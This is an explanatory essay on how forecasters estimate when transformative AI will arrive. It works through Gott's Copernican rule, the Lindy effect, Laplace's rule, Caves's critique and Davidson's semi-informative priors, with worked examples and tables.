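# How forecasters should account for their position in time when predicting transformative AI

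## What it means to know how early or late we are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Forecasters know how long people have been working on AI but not how much longer it will take to build transformative AI, so they can't tell whether they live early in the process or near its end.

AI research is 70 years old in 2026, counting from the usual starting point, a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. That age is equally consistent with our being early or late. If machines that match humans at nearly every mental task arrive in about 2034, 90% of the wait is over, but if they arrive in 2166, only a third of it is.

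The arithmetic is short. Call the years elapsed T and the share of the wait that is already over f. The years still to go are then

T × (1 − f) / f

If the time elapsed so far, T, is 70 years, then about 8 years remain if the elapsed share of the total, f, is 0.9, and 140 remain if f is one third. Forecasters know T from the calendar, so they only need to estimate f. A small change in f matters much more when f is low. Lowering f from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about ten years to the wait, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds more than a hundred.

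### The vocabulary

Writers define transformative AI differently. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), defined it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), proposed more testable criteria, such as AI having doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable.

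*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human. The term describes what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, but many forecasts use one term in place of the other. Definitions of AGI also vary. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) requires the machine to cost no more than a person doing the same job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the definition on Metaculus, a site where members of the public post forecasts, as both too strict and too loose, because it includes robotics, where progress lags, but leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights.

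In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People mostly quote only the *median*, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how spread out the distribution is. Two forecasters could share a median of 2040 even if one would be astonished to see AGI arrive in 2030 and the other wouldn't be surprised by 2030 or 2090.

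Earlier in 2026, prominent median forecasts ranged from about 2030 to 2050. The earlier date is Daniel Kokotajlo's, as given in Ord's essay for Forethought, for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The later date comes from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which uses a demanding definition of AGI and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a still earlier date for a different milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, AI will probably be good enough at AI research that a company would choose it over the best human team working without AI.

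Counting from 1956, a median forecast of 2030 puts the present about 95% of the way to transformative AI, and a median of 2050 puts it at 74%. Forecasters who disagree by twenty years about the date therefore still agree that, in calendar time, we are late in the process.

A few more terms describe how forecasters get to such numbers. A *prior* is whatever probabilities someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Often the evidence in question is an absence, namely that nobody has built AGI yet. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, usually a year, given that it hasn't happened so far. If the hazard rate stays at h a year, the chance of arrival within n years is

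1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A steady 3% chance per year of developing transformative AI gives about a 26% chance over ten years and an even chance after 23. But there's no particular reason for the rate to be steady. It might fall as failures accumulate, since they are evidence that the problem is hard, or it might rise as more people and money go in.

Forecasters often choose a prior by using a *reference class*, a set of past cases that they compare with the present one. Choosing the class takes judgment. AGI could belong with the technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, or with the technologies that transformed the nature of work, and the two sets may have different success rates. Forecasting from such comparisons is called taking the *outside view*. Taking the *inside view* means working from the details of the case itself, such as which skills AI systems still lack and how fast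 they are gaining new ones.

### Three measures of position

A position in time can mean a number of years, an amount of effort or a distance covered, and these come apart badly.

Years are the easiest measure because the count is indisputable once a forecaster has picked a starting date. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 makes the field 70 years old in 2026, but that starting date is a convention. John McCarthy, who helped to organise the workshop, later wrote *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a note on how far the event was the beginning of AI, and he pointed out that thoughts about thinking machines were already old by then. Some choices of date hardly matter. Researchers met in Paris in 1951 to discuss cybernetics, and starting there turns 70 years into 75. Other choices matter a good deal. If a forecaster thinks that serious work only began around 2000, the field is 26 years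 old, and AGI in 2034 would put 2026 at 76% of the way instead of 90%.

Counting the years spent on AI research misleadingly gives 1957 and 2026 equal weight. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people for two months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. A laboratory with a thousand researchers does that much work in about half a working day. Some forecasters therefore measure *effort*, either in researcher-years or in the computation that goes into AI systems.

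Forecasters have to estimate both how many researchers have worked on AI and how much computation the field has used. They must decide who counts as an AI researcher, such as whether to include a chip designer or a statistician in 1985, and whether to add up all the computation in the field or only what went into the largest systems. It also isn't obvious which kind of effort matters. In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues thought that computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and that the real shortage was of good programs. In 2021 Karnofsky noted that machine learning models had only come within range of the size of insect brains in the previous decade or so, which means that the field's first fifty years count for very little if size is what matters.

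The same year can be late by the calendar but early by effort. Suppose, for illustration, that the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every five years and that AGI arrives in 2046. By the calendar, 2026 is 70 years into a 90-year wait, or 78% of the way. But total effort doubles four more times between 2026 and 2046, so the work done by 2026 is only one sixteenth of the final total, or about 6%.

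The choice of what to count changes the forecast. Davidson's central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

*Distance covered* is the measure people care about, but they disagree widely about it. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI systems were already AGI, which would make the distance left zero. Ord uses a somewhat higher threshold but grants that the matter is debatable. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, lists continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems, and still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam examined data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI and concluded that the systems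 do far worse on messy real work than the famous benchmark charts suggest. He published it in November, the same month Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027.

These people have plenty of data, but they haven't agreed on an endpoint, and a forecaster's estimate of where it lies can change. A popular yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to date the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that update Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought this would take from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Since he assumed that time horizons double every four months, this change brought his forecast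 forward by a little over six months, on top of any progress made by the model itself. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described it as unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Even the people who measure progress most carefully therefore don't know how much is needed in total.

Even if forecasters knew how much progress remained before transformative AI, they couldn't predict a date without knowing how fast that progress would happen. A field that took 70 years to get halfway might need another 70 years for the rest, or five.

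### Three kinds of humility

It therefore seems sensible to tell forecasters to be humble, but people mean at least three different things by "humble."

Some mean that forecasters shouldn't assume their own time is special. Philosophers and physicists have a version of this called the *temporal Copernican principle*, the assumption that someone observing a thing is not doing so at a special moment in its lifetime. People who take this view will be suspicious of any claim that the present generation happens to be living through the last few percent of the wait for transformative AI. Karnofsky responds to this suspicion. He thinks there are many reasons to regard this century as unusual even before looking at AI in detail, and he adds that the history of AI is short and investment in it is growing fast.

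Others mean that a forecaster shouldn't claim to know how far away AGI is. Someone who is humble in this way won't say that it is two breakthroughs away, or twenty.

Others mean that a forecaster should spread probability widely over the possible dates, as Ord does with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. This claim is about the width of the distribution and doesn't restrict where its middle falls.

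The three kinds of humility can push a forecast in opposite directions, even though they sound alike. To compare their effects, we can take a forecaster in 2026 who extrapolates recent progress and gets a median AGI arrival date of 2034, with a narrow spread that leaves a 2% chance of arrival by 2028.

| Forecast made in 2026 | Median | Chance of AGI by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation with a narrow spread | 2034 | 2% |
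| Same median with a wide spread | 2034 | 10% |
| 2026 is an ordinary point in the years of the wait | 2096 | 3% |
| 2026 is an ordinary point in the total effort | 2031 | 24% |

The top two rows are assumptions. The forecaster keeps the median and widens the tails, and the chance of a very early arrival rises fivefold. The other two rows have to be calculated, and neither uses the extrapolation.

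If 2026 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait for AGI, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, with at least 70 more years to go. The median arrival date is therefore 2096. For AGI to arrive by 2028, the present would have to fall in the last 2 years of a 72-year wait, which has a 2 in 72 chance, or about 3%.

If we count effort instead of years, and total effort again doubles every five years, there is an even chance that at least half of all the effort has already happened. In that case, transformative AI arrives within one more doubling, by 2031. The chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 2^(−2/5), or about 24%. A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made much the same argument about people interested in the timing of AI. If their number grows exponentially, the median one lives just one doubling before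 the end.

Two forecasters can both decline to treat their own moment as special and still reach forecasts 65 years apart, because one counted years and the other counted the work done. The principle doesn't determine which count is right. Worse, a forecaster who counts in years and wants both to avoid treating the present as special and to spread probability widely over possible dates gets two conflicting probabilities for 2028, 3% from the first aim and 10% from the second.

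Admitting uncertainty about how far away AGI is can move a forecast in either direction, depending on where the forecaster started. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2036 a 1% chance because today's systems can't learn on the job is claiming to know something about how much progress is still needed. So is an enthusiast who gives it 70% because of a rising chart. If both drop that claim and fall back on a prior such as Davidson's, which ignores how capable the systems look and gives around 8%, the enthusiast will expect AGI much later than before, and the sceptic will think it eight times as likely by 2036.

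## Predicting the time remaining from the time elapsed

If a forecaster doesn't know what fraction of a wait has passed, the simplest assumption is that every fraction is equally likely. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, built a forecasting formula on that idea in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). He reasoned by analogy with astronomy. Only a few of the places where an observer could be are special, so any given observer probably isn't in one of them. Gott took the same to be true of moments in time.

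Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, traced the idea to a holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall. The wall was eight years old. He hadn't come to see it go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random point in its life, which gave him an even chance of being there during the middle half. If he was at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the wall's life was over and the other three quarters would last 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters were over and the last quarter would take 2⅔ years. So he told a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

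The general rule takes one more step. Call the age of the thing T and the share of its life that is over f. It will last at least a further t only if f is T/(T + t) or smaller. If f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of that is

T / (T + t)

The median time remaining therefore equals the age. Gott usually gave 95% intervals, which run from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age.

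### A hazard rate that falls with age

Under Gott's rule the hazard rate at age T is 1/T. An 8-year-old wall has a 1 in 9 chance of coming down within the next year, and an 80-year-old wall has a 1 in 81 chance. A commenter in *greatest lower bound for agi*, an online discussion, overlooked this decline. The commenter applied the rule when AI research was 62 years old, got a 50% chance of AGI in the next 62 years, and spread it evenly to reach about 0.8% a year. The rule gives 1.6% for the first of those years, because the hazard is highest at the start.

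This pattern is known as the *Lindy effect*, after a New York delicatessen where comedians speculated about how long shows would run. Things that don't wear out, such as books or ideas, tend to have more time remaining the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, expresses the average time remaining as the age, T, multiplied by a constant, a. This equation holds only if lifetimes follow a power law, with a hazard rate of (1 + 1/a)/T.

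The constant matters more than the slogan suggests. If the *average* time remaining equals the age, then a is 1 and the hazard rate is 2/T, twice Gott's. For a 70-year wait, that gives a 23% chance of an end within ten years and a median of 29 more years. If the *median* time remaining equals the age, as in Gott's rule, the ten-year chance is 12.5% and the median is 70 more years. Both forecasters could say that they expect the wait to last as long again. (Gott's rule is the limit as a grows without bound, so its average time remaining is infinite.)

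*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) showed that the effect appears not only when the true hazard rate falls, but also when it is constant or even rising, as long as the forecaster is unsure how high it is. Suppose a research problem has either a 1% or a 10% chance of being solved each year, and the two look equally likely at the outset. The forecaster's estimate for the first year is the average, 5.5%. Twenty years of failure are much more likely if the problem is hard, so by then the forecaster is 87% sure that it is, and the estimate for the next year has dropped to 2.2%. After 70 years it is 1.0%. The estimate falls because the forecaster is learning which kind of problem it is, even though the problem itself hasn't changed.

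### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Forecasters more often get to the same place by way of *Laplace's rule of succession*, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After S successes in N trials, the rule gives the next trial a chance of

(S + 1) / (N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps the estimated chance of an unprecedented event above zero. If each year of AI research since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year.

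Laplace's rule depends on the number of trials, but a stretch of time has no natural division into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, a report for the research organisation Epoch, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this with two imaginary seismologists whose region has gone a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten failed trials of a year each. She multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

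The two seismologists had the same evidence but started from different beliefs. Before seeing any data, the seismologist who counts in decades gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance. Her colleague gave it a 1 in 11 chance, because a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first year makes ten quiet years in a row unlikely.

Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to cut time into ever finer slices and see where the answer settles. With N slices in the past decade, the chance of another quiet decade is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. In general, if there has been no success in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

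1 / (1 + t/T)

Multiplying the top and bottom by T gives T/(T + t), which is Gott's rule again. This derivation does not use the Copernican principle.

The repair still relies on an imaginary success. Sevilla and Erdil also tried a prior that favours no unit of time, but with no successes on record it gave a 100% chance of nothing happening, however long the period ahead, so they had to add a success to get a sensible answer. They warn that this makes the rule a poor guide when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. In 1957, for example, a year after the Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 1958. Davidson's semi-informative priors are meant to fix this sort of fault.

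### What the rule gives for AI

An AGI forecast made at the end of 2026 depends heavily on the chosen start date but hardly at all on the length of each time slice. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 12.3% chance of AGI within ten years, and the repaired rule gives 12.5%.

| Counting from | Years elapsed | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12.5% | 2096 |
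| 2000, if serious work began then | 26 | 28% | 2052 |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 42% | 2040 |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 71% | 2030 |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. A forecaster who likes the rule for its modest assumptions can get almost any median date in this century by choosing the start date.

Starting the clock when success first became possible requires knowing how much computing power AGI needs, which nobody can know until somebody has built it. In the discussion under *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a forum post that counted AI research as 65 years old, a commenter suggests starting in about 2000, when computers may have become powerful enough, but concedes that this is circular.

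Counting from 2012 or 2022 also makes it hard to claim that the present is a random moment in the period since, as Gott's rule requires. People choose those dates because something exciting started then, and they are making forecasts now for much the same reason. Gott wouldn't use his rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin.

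The rule also gives the same forecast for AI as for anything else of the same age. In 1993 three mathematicians at Southampton applied it to Britain's Conservative government, which had then held power for 14 years. They predicted with 95% confidence that the government would last between 4.3 more months and 546 more years, and it lost office in 1997. Deep learning is also 14 years old if counted from 2012, so the rule gives the same range for the wait until AGI.

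A commenter on the 2015 post pointed out that Gott's rule predicts when the current period of research will end, which could happen without AGI if people give up, run out of resources or find that AGI is impossible. Treating the whole 12.5% as the chance of AGI assumes that none of those things will happen.

### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves thought that a single formula for predicting how long anything will last had to be wrong, and he set out to find the mistake. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) begins with cases where the answer is already known. Suppose you meet a stranger on her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 95% chance of living between 1.3 and 1,950 more years, an even chance of reaching 100, and a one in three chance of reaching 150.

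Caves returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), with an example that helps explain his diagnosis. A fan at a baseball game stands up and announces that half the people in the stadium are in the first half of their lives. This is roughly true, and would be whether people lived for 20 years or 2,000. Caves accepts that the Copernican principle supports statements of this kind. If you know that something is in progress but have no idea when it began, you should think it equally likely to be at any point in its life.

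Then the fan gives the 60-year-old in the next seat an even chance of reaching 120. That doesn't follow, because once the fan knows the man's age, the only useful comparison is with other people his age, not with the rest of the stadium. The fraction of 60-year-olds who reach 120 depends on how long people live, which can't be inferred from the Copernican principle.

In Caves's account, learning the age does only one thing to the forecast. It rules out every total duration shorter than the age. The remaining possibilities keep their relative odds, and the forecaster scales them up so that they add to 100%. If Q(x) is the chance, judged beforehand, that the thing lasts at least x years, then the chance that something of age T lasts another t is

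Q(T + t) / Q(T)

Gott knew that the Berlin Wall had gone up in 1961, eight years earlier. By Caves's reasoning, he should have started with his beliefs about how long such walls last, ruled out any lifespan under eight years, and made no other adjustment.

This formula also shows what someone must believe to use Gott's rule. The ratio equals T/(T + t) only if Q(x) is proportional to 1/x, so the prior probability of a total duration T must be proportional to 1/T². This prior has no built-in time scale and has the same shape in minutes as in centuries. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet for things with no identifiable time scale, and is justified only for them. The birthday forecast is absurd because a human life has an obvious time scale of about 80 years.

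Sevilla and Erdil reach the same prior in a different way. In an appendix, they consider computer programs that print k zeros and then switch to ones. They assign each program a probability based on how long it takes to write k down, which works out to roughly 1/k². This prior again gives Gott's rule.

### Gott's replies

Gott had defended the rule with a different prior, proportional to 1/T, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. Caves thinks Gott's calculation fails to account for long-lived things being more likely than short-lived ones to be in progress when someone happens to look. Once the forecaster includes this, the 1/T prior no longer gives Gott's rule.

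Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that this correction is right when the forecaster has real data on how long such things last, but makes no difference when the typical duration could be anything. In that case, weighting towards longer-lived cases just gives back the 1/T prior. Caves also derives Gott's rule from a 1/T prior on things *already known to be in progress*. So their real disagreement is over how often a forecaster knows nothing about the typical duration, not over the mathematics.

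Gott wrote that he uses the prior because he doesn't know what the scale is, not because he thinks there isn't one. He borrowed an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers. A clock in front of each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. The astronaut knows nothing about geysers on this planet, but she should surely expect one that has been erupting for ten years to outlast one that started ten minutes ago. An eruption's age matters because it's her only clue to how long eruptions last. Ord explained the Lindy effect the same way.

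Gott also conceded that actuarial data, where they exist, will predict better than his rule. He compared the two methods to telescopes that locate the same star within boxes of different sizes. His rule gives the larger box, which is less informative but not wrong.

To challenge Gott's rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department in 1999. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of doing so, and Caves offered him odds of 2 to 1, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". He later explained that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, but that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. All six dogs had died by June 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

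Gott's answer about the dogs is a problem for AI forecasters. If the rule holds only for a random member of a group, chosen without regard to age, it doesn't help forecasters with one particular thing whose age they know, such as AI research.

### Tests on real durations

Gott tested his rule on New York shows and world leaders, using those running or in office on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. Of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows, 40 had closed by the time of his 2007 paper, all within his 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for another 10, while *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, not far below the upper limit. Of the 313 heads of state and government, 312 cases were settled by July 2003, and the rule was right in 295 of them, or 94.55%.

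These results are a weak test of Gott's rule. The top of his interval is 1,521 times the bottom, so most guesses of that width would succeed. More importantly, the shows and leaders were picked by date, without regard to how long they had already lasted. About 95% of them should be in the middle 95% of their runs or terms whatever the true distribution of durations, so a success rate near 95% can't show that the rule works for a show or leader when we know how long it has lasted so far.

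The long-range forecasts are more revealing. Late in 1999, less than a year before *Cats* closed, Caves calculated that the rule gave the show, which had run for 6,263 days, a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years.

There is better evidence that age predicts time remaining in some fields. Gott cites a study of 2,256 world leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they examined. That supports a Lindy effect among leaders, though not a hazard rate of 1/T.

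Another baseball prediction is the closest thing to a test on the AI question, because it concerns a wait for something that hadn't yet happened. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Gott gave a 95% chance that they would win between 1999 and 5077, if the team still existed, and they won in 2005. Caves calculated that Gott's rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. Assuming that each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year would have given 26%. One win isn't enough to tell which estimate was better, but taking account of the number of clubs more than doubled the forecast.

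### How people make these predictions

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people reason as Gott does. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict the total duration or size of everyday things from the amount so far. Their questions were similar to asking how long a man who is now 60 will live, or how much a film that has taken $40 million so far will earn in total. Someone using Gott's rule would double both numbers and answer 120 years and $80 million.

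People adjusted their predictions to the kind of thing they were predicting. Their predictions for lifespans fitted the bell-shaped distribution that lifespans roughly follow, while their predictions for film earnings fitted a power law, in which most films make little and a few make fortunes. They did well even on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgments closely match the real statistics of the world. People seemed to start from the durations they thought plausible for that kind of thing, as Caves recommends.

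Other psychologists doubt that individuals are this good. A later paper, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, points out that the accurate predictions were averages over many people, and explores whether individuals using simple rules of thumb could produce the same averages. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) criticised the wider theory that the mind makes near-optimal statistical inferences, and accused its supporters of fitting explanations after the fact.

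Even on the favourable reading, people predicted well where they had seen or heard of many examples. Nobody has any examples of completed waits for AGI, and that is the strongest reason to consider using Gott's rule at all to predict when it will arrive.

### Whether AI research has a time scale

By Caves's test, the rule suits transformative AI only if the wait for it has no identifiable time scale. This is plausible in one respect, because we have no other civilisation's AI research to compare with ours, and serious people have estimated the remaining time at anything from a couple of years to more than a century.

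But a scale-free prior over calendar years doesn't account for the growth of AI research, which has its own time scale. According to figures quoted in the 2015 forum post, the number of AI publications roughly doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about half every five years until 2010.

One solution is to apply Gott's rule to effort instead of years, as the post went on to do. If total effort doubles every five years, as in the earlier example, the chance of AGI within n years is 1 − 2^(−n/5), or 75% within ten years. This formula doesn't include the age of the field, so it no longer matters whether research began in 1956 or 2012. The hazard rate is constant at about 13% a year, whereas under the Lindy effect in calendar time it would fall as the field aged. The post, written in 2015, gave an even chance of AI by 2020 and a 95% chance by 2035. A missed median is weak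 evidence against a method, but the forecast depends entirely on effort continuing to grow at the same rate and on effort being the right thing to count.

Caves also offered a compromise for cases where both age and a time scale seem to matter. He sets the hazard rate at

(1/T) × (T/τ)^β

where τ is the time scale and β, between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gets. When β is 0 this is Gott's rule, and when β is 1 the hazard rate is constant and age is irrelevant. He tried it on the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of another 123 years, but with a time scale of 60 years the chance fell to 31% at half weight and 13% at full weight.

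Suppose the time scale for AI is 30 years, about the length of a generation of researchers. The chances of AGI by the end of 2036 are then as follows.

| Weight on a 30-year time scale | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gott's rule) | 12.5% | 42% |
| Half | 19% | 34% |
| Full | 28% | 28% |

Giving the time scale more weight makes the start date matter less. At full weight, it no longer matters whether the start date is 1956 or 2012, but the forecast then depends on the 30-year time scale, which is only an illustration. To replace it with a defensible number, a forecaster has to know something about how long similar projects take.

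## Priors built from the failure to develop AGI so far

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risks of AI, Davidson imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and receives one bulletin a year. Each bulletin reports how much time, labour and computation has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but not what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a particular year.

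His central estimate, as of the end of 2020, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He thought other reasonable assumptions could put the 2036 figure anywhere from 1% to 18%. He chose 2036 because Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule with yearly trials starting in 1956 gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. People very rarely finish ambitious research projects that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, ranging from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with monthly ones.

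Laplace's rule counts only the lack of AGI so far as a reason to doubt that it will arrive next year. It leaves out the fact that hard research problems usually take a long time, which forecasters could already have considered in 1956. A forecaster who ignores this starts with too high a probability of AGI, and that probability is still too high after 64 years of failure. For the same reason, Davidson, like Caves, distrusts the assumption that things will continue for as long as they have already lasted.

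### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* is the number of imaginary successes added to the record. The more there are, the more slowly the forecaster moves away from the first-trial probability as failures come in.
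- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count.
- The *trial definition* is the amount of time or effort that makes up one trial.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n). When the forecaster combines several years, as the seismologists did, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of AGI within the next t years is

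t / (N − 1 + n + t)

Davidson's preferred value of N for calendar years is 300. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure and with 16 years left until the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. At the end of 2026 it is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

The formula is Gott's rule with N − 1 years added to the age. With N = 300, a forecaster in 2026 treats a 70-year-old field as if it were 369 years old and gets a median wait of another 369 years. In Caves's terms, Davidson has given the wait for AGI a time scale of about 300 years.

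The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from having ten years left before 2036 instead of sixteen. The forecaster learns little from the six extra failures, which only lower the chance for a single year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. AI systems improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but the isolated forecaster learned from the bulletins only that AGI hadn't arrived, which they already expected.

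The number of virtual successes determines how much failures lower the estimated probability. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of failure follow. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks a century of failure should lower the chance by more than ten virtual successes would imply and by much less than a tenth of one would, so he prefers between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range barely changes his calendar-year forecast for 2036, which is 3.6% with 0.5 and 4.2% with 1.

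The "first trial" of AGI is hard to define, because nobody in 1957 made an attempt that might have worked, and research doesn't come in natural units. Davidson therefore chooses the probability and the unit together. A forecaster might decide, for example, that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years of research, and then work out the matching first-trial probability, whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The first-trial probability thus expresses a belief about a much longer period. With one-year trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century and a 50% chance in the first three centuries.

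### Where the figure of 1/300 comes from

The choice of first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. The table uses the formula above, with calendar-year trials from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | By 2036, as of the end of 2020 | By 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
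| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which he bases on four reference classes.

He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, this record could support a first-trial probability as high as 1/50. But it excludes fields that are still trying or have given up, so he also offers a more cautious estimate of 1/300, and a floor of 1/3000 for anyone who thinks AGI is exceptionally hard.

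His next class, technologies that changed the nature of work and society, gives an upper bound instead, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind. If there have been two such transformations in history, and the chance of another in any year depends on how much technological progress happens that year, then the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He finds this class somewhat informative, although there may be no past technology with an impact comparable to AGI's.

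A third reference class is a check on the method. In 2020, scientists were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If the same reasoning, applied to all ten, implied that several would arrive within a decade, it would be flawed. Davidson takes this as a reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading, but he gives little weight to the exact numbers.

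The best data come from the class he considers least relevant, notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long these stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

Davidson combined these by judgment, without a formula. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and Alan Turing's. So the 1/300 is an educated guess, though at least readers can see what went into it and replace it with their own. (Anyone who meets the number second-hand should check it.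 Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made that chance 15%.)

### Why the start date matters less

Under Gott's rule, a forecaster can get almost any answer by moving the start date. With a low first-trial probability, the start date affects the answer much less. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2026.

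| Counting from | Gott's rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 28% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 42% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 71% | 8.8% | 3.2% |

A forecaster who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years without it, so ignoring most of those years barely changes their forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/1070.

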